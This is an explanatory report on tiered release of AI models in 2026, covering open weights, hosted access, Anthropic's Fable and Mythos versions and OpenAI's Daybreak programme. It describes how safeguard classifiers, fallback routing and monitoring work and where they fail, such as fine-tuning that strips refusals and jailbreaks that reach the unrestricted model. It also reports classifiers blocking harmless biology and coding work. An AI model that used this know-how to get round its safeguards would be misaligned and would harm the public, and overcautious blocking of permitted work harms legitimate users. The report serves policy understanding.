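# Tiered release of one AI model: different safeguards for different users, open release, and government control of access

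## What is being released, and who can control it

Tiered release means offering one artificial intelligence (AI) model in several versions, with different safeguards for different groups of users. In 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, adopted it commercially. Both let the general public use a version with strict safeguards and approved organisations, mostly in computer security, use a version with fewer. The practice set off a dispute over whether the developer, the government, or nobody should decide which users get what. Much of that dispute depends on what a company hands over when it releases a model.

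### Weights and hosted access

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers that the developer adjusts during training to improve its predictions. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019 and is small by today's standards, has about 1.5 billion weights. Training is expensive, but the resulting weights are stored in files that anyone who has them can copy. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can also run the model without asking the developer, or change it by training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

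Most users never hold the weights. They use an app such as ChatGPT or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. The model stays on computers that the developer or its business partners control. API customers pay by usage. Anthropic, for example, charges $10 for every million tokens (word fragments) that go into its model Claude Fable 5 and $50 for every million that come out.

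A developer that rents out access to a model keeps a good deal of power over it after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a system's capabilities, lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit how many requests a customer sends, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user, or withdraw the model altogether. In June 2026, Anthropic took its two newest models offline within days of launch to comply with a US government directive, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have closed its own service but done nothing about copies that others had downloaded.

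In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* points out that customers can run the model on their own machines, adapt it to specialised work and often pay less. Researchers can also examine the model directly. But nobody can recall the weights once they are released, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states categorically. A person with a copy can remove the safeguards, connect the model to other software and pass the result on, and the developer may never know. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

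Some safeguards are still possible with open release. The websites that distribute open weights could check who downloads them, and a developer can hide a watermark in the weights so that investigators can recognise a copy later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends both, but acknowledges that a user can defeat the watermark with some effort. Hosting, however, gives control only as long as the weights stay secret. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights afterwards. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

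### Safeguards and dual use

Safeguards are the measures that keep a model from helping with harmful requests. A modern hosted model has several layers of them, and OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The developer first trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. Separate AI systems called classifiers then check each answer as the model writes it. In higher-risk cases, a suspicious result can pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation to determine whether the user may see the answer. The company can also look across a customer's conversations for patterns that no single conversation would reveal.

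Most of these safeguards run on the host's computers and are not included in the weights. A developer can publish a classifier alongside an open-weight model, but users can leave it switched off. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning can remove them. So a developer can set different safeguards for different customers only while it hosts the model. The rest of this report therefore treats tiered release as a form of hosted access.

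The reason for wanting different settings is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge can serve both protection and attack. In cybersecurity the plainest example is an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to break into a computer. In Anthropic's testing, its Mythos model needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. A security team can run such code on its organisation's machines to find which ones still lack the repair, and an attacker can use it to break into those same machines.

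Gene therapies often use adeno-associated viruses to carry genetic material into a patient's cells, and researchers alter these viruses to make them better carriers. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Its Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic worries that the same ability could help somebody design a dangerous virus. The test shows how close a useful skill can be to a dangerous one, but it is only a modest basis for that worry, since Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

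Suppose a hospital's security team asks a model for a working exploit against the software that holds its patient records, and an anonymous user sends the identical request. Blocking both requests denies the hospital a tool it could use to protect patients, while allowing both gives a stranger a way into the hospital's systems. A better classifier helps only where the requests differ, and OpenAI acknowledges that defensive and offensive work can look similar at first. Past conversations may give a clue, but the main difference is who the users are and which systems they have permission to test. Neither user can prove this in a prompt, so someone has to check it separately and then give the hospital looser safeguards than the stranger gets.

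### Four kinds of access

News reports use "release" for arrangements that have little in common. The table separates four of them, each with a product from 2026.

| Kind of access | Who can use the model | Who decides | Who can end access | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone able to download and run it | Nobody, after publication | Nobody, for existing copies | Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
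| Broad hosted access | Anyone who opens an account and keeps to the rules | The developer | The developer | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 |
| Access for vetted users | People or organisations that pass a check | The developer | The developer | Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 |
| Access that a government must approve | Customers that officials have cleared | The government, working through the developer | The developer or the government | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in its preview of June 2026 |

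People most often confuse open weights with broad hosted access, because both make a model "publicly available". The Chinese company Xiaomi released the weights of MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026, as TechNode (2026) reported in *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*. Anthropic also opened Fable 5 to the general public, but kept the weights. The term "open source" adds to the confusion. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a fully open release as one that includes the training data and code as well as the weights, and many open-weight models come without that data and code.

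Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of security specialists and operators of important infrastructure. Vetted users of Mythos 5 do not receive the model's weights.

The hardest distinction to draw is between vetting by a developer and approval by a government. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, each approved by the US government, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary. In practice, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports, the company supplied names, officials responded with feedback, and customers had to get clearance before they could use the model. A White House official told CNBC in July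 that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The denial may be legally correct, but it made little difference to a company waiting for clearance, so the table goes by whether customers needed clearance in practice.

Products also move between the rows. OpenAI presented the preview as a short step towards general availability. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic needed official permission to bring the model back even for a small group, so for a time Mythos 5 also belonged in the bottom row.

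### GPT-2 and the first staged release

Withholding a model was a novelty on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained on text from 8 million web pages, and published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the dangers of releasing the full model: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam, all produced automatically and in bulk. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the work, and claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and allow more time for discussion.

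A day after the decision, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively, and that some thought the model was nothing special. OpenAI continued with what it called a staged release. It published a version with 355 million parameters (roughly, weights) in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion version in November. Meanwhile, it shared the larger versions with selected research partners, some under a legal agreement.

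By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience in language modelling, then built their own version of the largest model and published its weights before OpenAI released the original. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that delaying a release protects the public only if the model is hard to replicate, and that GPT-2 was not.

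When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its researchers had watched public forums, where they found talk of misusing GPT-2 but little sign that the people talking could do it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) noted in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that such monitoring would miss a skilled criminal group or a state. The danger was real, since partners at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. The episode is weak evidence about whether caution prevents harm, because the delay may have helped or the model may have been too crude to be worth abusing. It is better evidence about how long withholding a model keeps a developer ahead, since OpenAI's head start lasted well under a year.

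OpenAI changed its method for its next model, GPT-3. In June 2020 it offered the model through an API, at first only to approved customers, and reviewed each proposed application before it could go live. OpenAI (2020) gave misuse as one reason, because a company can adjust access to a hosted model if harmful uses turn up but cannot do so with a published one. It said it also wanted the income. Companies still have both motives for tiered release, and it is often hard for outsiders to tell which one explains a given restriction.

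In 2019, OpenAI published four models of increasing size in stages, and it could not withdraw a model once it was published. Under the 2026 tiers, Anthropic and OpenAI each keep control of a single model, vary the safeguards around it, and can later change any customer's access.

### Where the positions part

Supporters of developer control want the company that built and hosts a model to decide who gets the less restricted version. Supporters of open release want developers to publish the weights, so that no company or state can choose who benefits. Supporters of government control want public officials to approve who can use the most capable version, or when it is released, because they see the risks as a matter of national security.

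These positions differ on four questions. Can safeguards keep the public version of a model from doing what the restricted version does, even when a determined user tries to get past them? How long does a restriction keep a capability scarce before someone else builds or publishes an equivalent? Which defenders and which countries must go without it in the meantime? If a government keeps the list of approved users, can anyone outside that government find out why a name is missing and get the decision changed?

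## How one model is released in several versions

A developer that wants several versions of a model can keep the same weights and change the safeguards around them, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The developer can also train the model further until it refuses less, which produces new weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Customers may not notice the difference, since either method gives them a model that helps with more requests. The difference matters when someone gets past the outer safeguards, because only the refusals trained into the weights remain.

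### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's tiers grew out of Project Glasswing, which it started in April 2026. The programme gave a limited group of security specialists and critical software providers access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic would not offer to the public without stronger safeguards. By June, Anthropic judged that it had built those safeguards. It released Fable 5 to everyone and let Glasswing members move from the preview to Mythos 5.

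Suppose the hospital security team from the earlier example asks Fable 5 for a working exploit against its patient-records software. Classifiers check the request while the model processes it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Fable 5.1, describes the two stages of this check. First, a detector called a probe screens all traffic using the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and flags anything that appears to concern cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines each flagged conversation, and the system combines its result with the probe's to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second classifier on harmful exchanges and on attacks generated by its own automated systems. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out by itself, because it expects widespread abuse to take that form.

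The hospital's request should fail the check, because Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to stop exploit development no matter who asks. The system then passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and tells the user about the switch. Anthropic calls this a fallback and considers it far better than a refusal. It probably is for someone whose harmless question triggered a classifier. The hospital may gain little, because Opus 4.8 is weaker at this work and Anthropic applies cyber safeguards to its Opus models too.

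Fallback also limits what the public version can do. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers divert the test questions to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no more help than the older model did, but this holds only as long as the classifiers catch the requests. OpenAI had already used the same technique. Its *Cyber Safety* explains that monitors on GPT-5.3-Codex, a model from February 2026, send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

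Now suppose the hospital belongs to Project Glasswing and sends the same request to Mythos 5. The request reaches the same weights, but Anthropic has lifted the cyber safeguards for Glasswing members, so nothing diverts it and the model can write the exploit. A hospital outside the project could not sign up in June, because Anthropic was adding partners itself, in consultation with the US government, and was still planning a programme that security organisations could apply to.

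Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights, training Fable 5 to refuse exploit requests would tend to make Mythos 5 refuse them too. Anthropic therefore has to let the underlying model comply with such requests and rely on the outer layer to block them when they come from the public. Anyone who gets an exploit request past Fable 5's classifiers reaches the same model that Glasswing members use, and Anthropic concedes that it probably cannot prevent every jailbreak.

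### What the classifiers cover

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered three domains: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic later published a list of the cybersecurity activities it intended to block, sorted by how much each favours attackers over defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
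| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a system to test its defences | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Repairing known flaws, reading security logs, analysing malware | Allow |

The tiers exist mainly because of the high-risk dual-use category, which includes the hospital's request. Anthropic plans to keep blocking such requests in Fable 5 until it can better limit them to people it knows are legitimate. Ransomware and similar prohibited uses are in a separate category because Anthropic believes they help attackers far more than defenders.

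When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it redirected most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, including many harmless ones. For years it had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer sure that this was enough, partly because its newer models could complete real laboratory tasks and partly because it worried about well-funded groups seeking help with dangerous research. Anthropic said it preferred this broad restriction to delaying the whole model while it built a more precise classifier.

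Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, which lets a competitor copy some of its abilities cheaply. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to do this with Claude, and that the copied abilities could end up in models without proper safeguards. Requests that its classifiers flag as possible distillation go to Opus 4.8. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, which had let distillers extract that reasoning. Blocking distillation also protects Anthropic from competitors, so the company would have a reason to do it even if the safety risk were small.

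Anthropic can lift the cyber and biology safeguards separately. Glasswing members received the model without the cyber safeguards. For selected biology researchers, Anthropic planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and leave the cyber ones in place. It used the name Mythos 5 for both versions, so no one can tell from the name alone what a particular customer can do with the model. For example, a drug company's version might still refuse to write an exploit.

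The two versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, cost the same at launch, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. At least on the published terms, a customer therefore could not avoid the safeguards by paying more.

### Keeping customers' data

Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable 5, for 30 days, even when the traffic came through other companies' cloud services. It wanted the data to find attacks spread over many harmless-looking requests, and also to spot new jailbreaks and see where its classifiers were blocking harmless work. It promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

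Many business customers do not want an AI company to store what they type. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the new models on 1 September 2026, changed the rule on storing this data by introducing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the data in cloud computers that it controls, and by default the customer's own staff carry out any human review. Anthropic says this gives as much privacy as storing nothing while still detecting misuse very well, but it had not yet put the system into general use when it made that claim.

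Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from the autumn. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retention. In June, Anthropic had argued that it needed 30 days of records to catch complex attacks. Three months later, it gave up those records for some customers before the system meant to replace them was available. It may have had good reason to trust those customers, but the change shows that the 30-day rule was partly a commercial choice, which Anthropic could relax when customers objected.

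### A version that refuses less

OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in three versions. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends the default version for general use and GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber for most defensive security work. Trusted Access for Cyber is a programme that vets security professionals and then loosens the safeguards for them. In May 2026 OpenAI opened the most permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to a smaller group of people who protect critical infrastructure.

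OpenAI illustrated the differences by asking for an exploit that demonstrates a publicly known flaw in widely used web software, and written documentation for it. Default GPT-5.5 either flagged the conversation or declined, and offered instead to build tools that check whether a system has the flaw. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit, built a vulnerable test server to try it on, and documented both.

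OpenAI then made a riskier request, to run the exploit against a live system. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and offered to plan a safe check of systems that the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber complied, broke into a test service and returned basic information about the machine. OpenAI chose these examples for an announcement, so they show where it meant to put the boundaries but are weak evidence of how reliably each version keeps to them.

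The three versions use both technical methods. OpenAI says that vetted users of GPT-5.5 get fewer refusals from classifiers, which is a change to the outer layer. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber further to make it more permissive. It did not intend this training to make the model much better at hacking, and warned that GPT-5.5-Cyber might not beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the previous variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, as fine-tuned both to refuse less and to do more. For example, it could look for weaknesses in a finished program without the source code, the human-readable text that programmers write. A "Cyber" model from OpenAI may therefore differ from its public counterpart only in how much it refuses, or also in what it can do.

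Separate training adds protection when someone gets a request past the classifiers on default GPT-5.5, because OpenAI also trained that model to decline some cybersecurity work. The first of OpenAI's examples includes such a refusal. But OpenAI has to produce and test another variant whenever it wants to offer a newer cyber model, whereas Anthropic can loosen or tighten its safeguards without changing the model. Customers also have to move when OpenAI retires an old variant. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027, less than nine months after the preview began.

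### From a pilot to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, which it called its most capable model for cybersecurity so far. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) admitted that earlier restrictions had hindered honest security work. In the pilot, individuals could prove their identity through an automated check, and security teams that needed an even more permissive model could ask for an invitation. All users were still banned from stealing data, making or spreading malware, or testing systems without permission.

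In April OpenAI added more tiers and announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tiers, starting with vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May. By late 2026 OpenAI ran the programme under the name Daybreak, with two levels of special access.

Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking fixes. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a customer's own systems, including exploit development. The names come from security teams, which call defenders the blue team and people who simulate attacks the red team. Organisations with Daybreak Red access can use GPT-5.6 Cyber, and those that get a further approval can also use GPT-6 Cyber.

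The effect of each level depends on the model. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the general-purpose models that refuse less for Blue users. GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for most Blue users. OpenAI had said it was working to reduce that model's refusals for Blue users, but it later did so only for those whose organisation also has Red approval. Blue makes no difference on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where a customer needs Red to get fewer refusals.

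Individuals now have less access to the newest models than they did in February. They can apply for Blue, but Red is open only to businesses and other organisations, with a few exceptions that nobody can apply for. OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, but an independent researcher who wants GPT-6.2 Astra to help with an exploit now depends on such a decision.

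### How OpenAI checks applicants

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid account. OpenAI also requires a setting called Advanced Account Security, which turns off sign-in by password and by codes sent by email or text message. The applicant must register at least two safer ways of signing in, including a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity to the website. After an identity check, OpenAI reviews the application and may still reject it. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October 2026 to meet the new security rules or lose their access.

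The physical key is meant to stop a criminal who cannot pass the identity check from stealing the account of somebody who has passed it. A software passkey on a phone does not meet the requirement, because OpenAI wants a secret that nobody can copy off the device. The key must also send signed information about its model during registration, so that OpenAI can verify what kind of key it is. An attacker could still take over a computer after its owner has signed in, or persuade an approved researcher to help.

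Organisations go through a different process, in which an administrator submits the application and may have to describe the organisation, its security skills, the work it plans to do and the accounts it will use. In May, an organisation could avoid the security settings for individual members by attesting that its sign-in system resisted phishing (attempts to trick staff into giving away their login details). OpenAI also considers whether an applicant can strengthen security outside the organisation. A large contract with OpenAI does not guarantee a place.

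After an organisation is approved, its administrators must still switch Daybreak on for the employees or software projects they choose. On the newer models, users must also turn it on for each request. This keeps the looser safeguards away from staff who don't need them. According to OpenAI, customers using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also send their requests from internet addresses on an approved list.

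Approved customers may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access or build it into a product for their own customers, so a security company cannot pass GPT-5.6 Cyber on to its clients. Some safeguards stay on. With Trusted Access to GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI continued to block the theft of login details and attacks on other people's systems. Daybreak users' requests can still be refused or sent to a weaker model if they look too risky or ambiguous.

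OpenAI learns much more from these checks about who is using the model than about what they are attacking. An employee of an approved company who decides to attack a rival, for example, has already passed the strictest part of the process. OpenAI makes the customer responsible for staying within the approved scope and monitors for misuse. In May it acknowledged that broader access would require more confidence about both the target and the authorisation.

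Monitoring is harder when OpenAI cannot see the traffic. Some customers have zero data retention, meaning OpenAI does not store their requests, and others reach the models through another company's platform. In April OpenAI warned that both groups might face limits on its more permissive models, because it would know less about the user and the purpose of a request. Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention. A customer that already has zero data retention must also set up an arrangement called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

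The process also produces errors, and applicants have limited ways to contest them. After a technical fault in its verification system, OpenAI removed some people's Blue access. It apologised and told them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it, though some applicants may be allowed another attempt. People in regions where OpenAI does not offer Daybreak cannot get approval.

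OpenAI's separate programme for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have a contract with the company. OpenAI reviews how they manage biological safety and security before giving them access.

### How Anthropic moved the boundary

The boundary between Fable and Mythos has changed several times since June. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a large change on 7 August. Fable 5's biology classifier is based on written rules about what to allow and what to block. Anthropic rewrote those rules after consulting internal and external experts, used them to produce new training examples, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 then fell back to another model about 85% less often on biology questions.

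The change mostly helps people who are not biologists. Fable 5 became more useful for understanding symptoms, interpreting laboratory results and studying biology, and it could better support doctors and nurses. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic used the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug, to explain why it could not go further. Scientists developed captopril by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier that blocks every question about isolating toxins would also block the research behind such a drug.

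Anthropic changed its limits on cybersecurity work with Fable 5.1 in September. The public version may now search source code for security flaws, but it may not write exploits or search compiled programs for flaws. The company reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled program. It accepts that some people have innocent reasons for examining compiled programs. The distinction is a rough substitute for knowing whether a user is a defender or an attacker, and it will work badly for widely used open-source software, whose code attackers can also read.

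Anthropic also had commercial reasons to loosen its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that interruptions had become a major complaint among developers. Joseph Perla, a company founder, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Anthropic expected the new cyber safeguards to interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session.

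Anthropic also replaced its improvised list of Mythos users with formal programmes. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards and leaves the other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. The Cyber Verification Program loosens cybersecurity safeguards for vetted security professionals. At first it covered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, which are less capable than Mythos, but Anthropic later began accepting applications for Mythos 5.1.

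Access also depended on location. When Anthropic restored Mythos 5 after the June withdrawal, US organisations got it back first, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* introduces a newer restricted model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which vetted organisations can get through the verification programmes.

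Some customers benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Those customers get the model's help with only this defensive task. Anthropic can reach more defenders this way than by vetting each one, but the product doesn't help a team that needs to test an exploit.

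The table shows the main versions as they stood in late 2026.

| Developer | Version | What differs | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Full safeguards, with fallback to an Opus model | No application needed |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 for cybersecurity | Same weights as Fable 5.1, looser cyber safeguards | Security teams, through the Cyber Verification Program |
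| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 for life sciences | Same weights as Fable 5.1, looser biology safeguards | Life science professionals, through the Life Sciences Verification Program |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Newer restricted model for cybersecurity and life sciences | Organisations, through the verification programmes |
| OpenAI | General-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | No Daybreak application needed |
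| OpenAI | Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models | Adults with a paid plan and a physical security key, organisations and governments |
| OpenAI | Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, plus access to GPT-5.6 Cyber | Businesses and other organisations |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Specialised cyber model with fewer refusals | Daybreak Red organisations, with separate approval |
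| OpenAI | Life science special access | Less restricted service for biology | Selected institutions with an OpenAI contract |

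## The case for developers deciding who gets the less restricted version

For most people, splitting the model into two versions ended the wait for access that began with Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that more than 95% of early Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The payments company Stripe, an early tester, reported that Fable 5 made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Work like this has little to do with hacking or viruses, so withholding the whole model would have kept the public from using it for such work with little gain in safety.

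The 95% figure counts sessions, not people, so it doesn't show how unevenly the restrictions affect users. At launch, Fable 5 might have passed a virologist's questions to Opus 4.8 in nearly every session and never done so for an accountant. Developers who defend tiers accept this unevenness and offer the virologist access to a less restricted version through vetting.

### What Anthropic found without the safeguards

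In its system card for the two models, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" working on chemical or biological weapons. Uplift means help that they could not have got elsewhere. The strongest evidence came from a harmless exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists.

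Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI. Anthropic inferred that the model could sometimes replace rare expertise. This worried the company because a shortage of experts is one of the main obstacles to developing new biological weapons.

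Six teams is a small sample, and Anthropic could not test whether the model's biological designs would work. It also found that the model rarely produced new ideas and sometimes continued with plans after noticing flaws in them. For these reasons it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. A company that is unsure whether its model has crossed such a threshold has a good reason to keep those capabilities away from people it doesn't know.

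Tiers do less against the most capable attackers, who would not need to apply for access or trick a classifier. Anthropic thought a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting at the unsafeguarded biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not believe such states were making this a priority.

### From structured access to defenders first

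Shevlane (2022) described the idea behind the tiers before the products existed. In *Structured Access*, he argued that developers should let people use an AI system without giving them the means to copy or alter it. He compared this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building. Some controls would limit use, through the model's training or through rules about who may use it and for what. Others would stop users from modifying or reproducing the model to escape those limits.

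Shevlane's starting point was that publishing only part of a system rarely works. Microsoft researchers had released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output could be offensive. Users could either do nothing with it or find replacement code and do everything, and publishing more or less of the system would not have limited them to harmless uses. A developer that hosted the model could instead give different kinds of users different tiers of access. Shevlane did not count the staged release of GPT-2 as structured access, because OpenAI had only chosen which files to publish.

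Structured access mainly aims to prevent misuse. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) adds that developers should use their control to give defenders an advantage over attackers, an approach it calls differential access. It objects that developers tend to ask how criminals might use a capability without asking which defenders could safely use it. It proposes promoting low-risk capabilities widely, managing access to riskier ones, and denying the most dangerous ones to everyone except a few selected defenders.

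Attackers may obtain similar tools anyway, by using open models slightly behind the best ones, stealing a model, or building their own. If defenders have to go without in the meantime, organisations become steadily more vulnerable. *Asymmetry by Design* calls this an "offensive overhang". One of the schemes it suggests is for a small, trusted group to use a new model to remove flaws from important software. Project Glasswing, which began the following year, closely resembles this scheme.

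OpenAI argues that even a short list of approved users can protect many people, because security companies build their findings into products that help customers who have no access to the restricted model. For example, a researcher with access might find a flaw, and a network company could block attacks on it while the software's maker prepares a fix. OpenAI calls this a "security flywheel". It offered supportive quotations from its partners but no measurement of how much safer their customers had become.

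### Widening access step by step

Developers say they can start with a short list of users and lengthen it as they learn. Anthropic has largely done this. In early May, about 40 organisations had Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In June, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries. In August, it let security teams at ordinary businesses use Mythos 5 to scan code, provided a person reviews the results, as Mboizi reported in *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (2026).

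Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) then announced three levels of access in October, all of which include Mythos 5.1. Access soon extended well beyond operators of power grids and makers of operating systems. Interact Software, which makes internal websites for employers, now uses Mythos 5.1 to look for weaknesses in its own product, according to its *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026).

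Some early users in Anthropic's pilot reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The consulting firm Booz Allen said one of its analysts reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

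Fixing flaws matters more than finding them, because attackers can still use a known flaw until someone fixes it. Anthropic (2026) admitted in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though finding flaws had become easier than ever. It expects checking them to become the bottleneck. The head start that tiered release gives defenders therefore helps less than the number of discovered flaws suggests, unless defenders also get the staff to deal with them.

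Defence is also not the only use of the restricted version. The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model* relays a Financial Times report from June that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. If the report is right, Anthropic has given early access to at least one attacker too, on the grounds that the attacker is on the right side. Somebody who agrees with that choice may still doubt that a private company should make it.

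### When to allow a request

Wybitul (2025) argues for vetting in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, using the example of a user who asks which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. As with the hospital's exploit, the wording of the request does not show whether the user is honest. An attacker can also split a forbidden question into several innocent ones like this, so Wybitul proposes requiring identity documents or professional certificates before the model answers them.

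He gives no formula, but a simple rule captures the reasoning. Let p be the chance that the user is malicious, H the harm that the answer would do in that case, and B the benefit if the user is honest. The developer should allow the request when

p × H < (1 − p) × B

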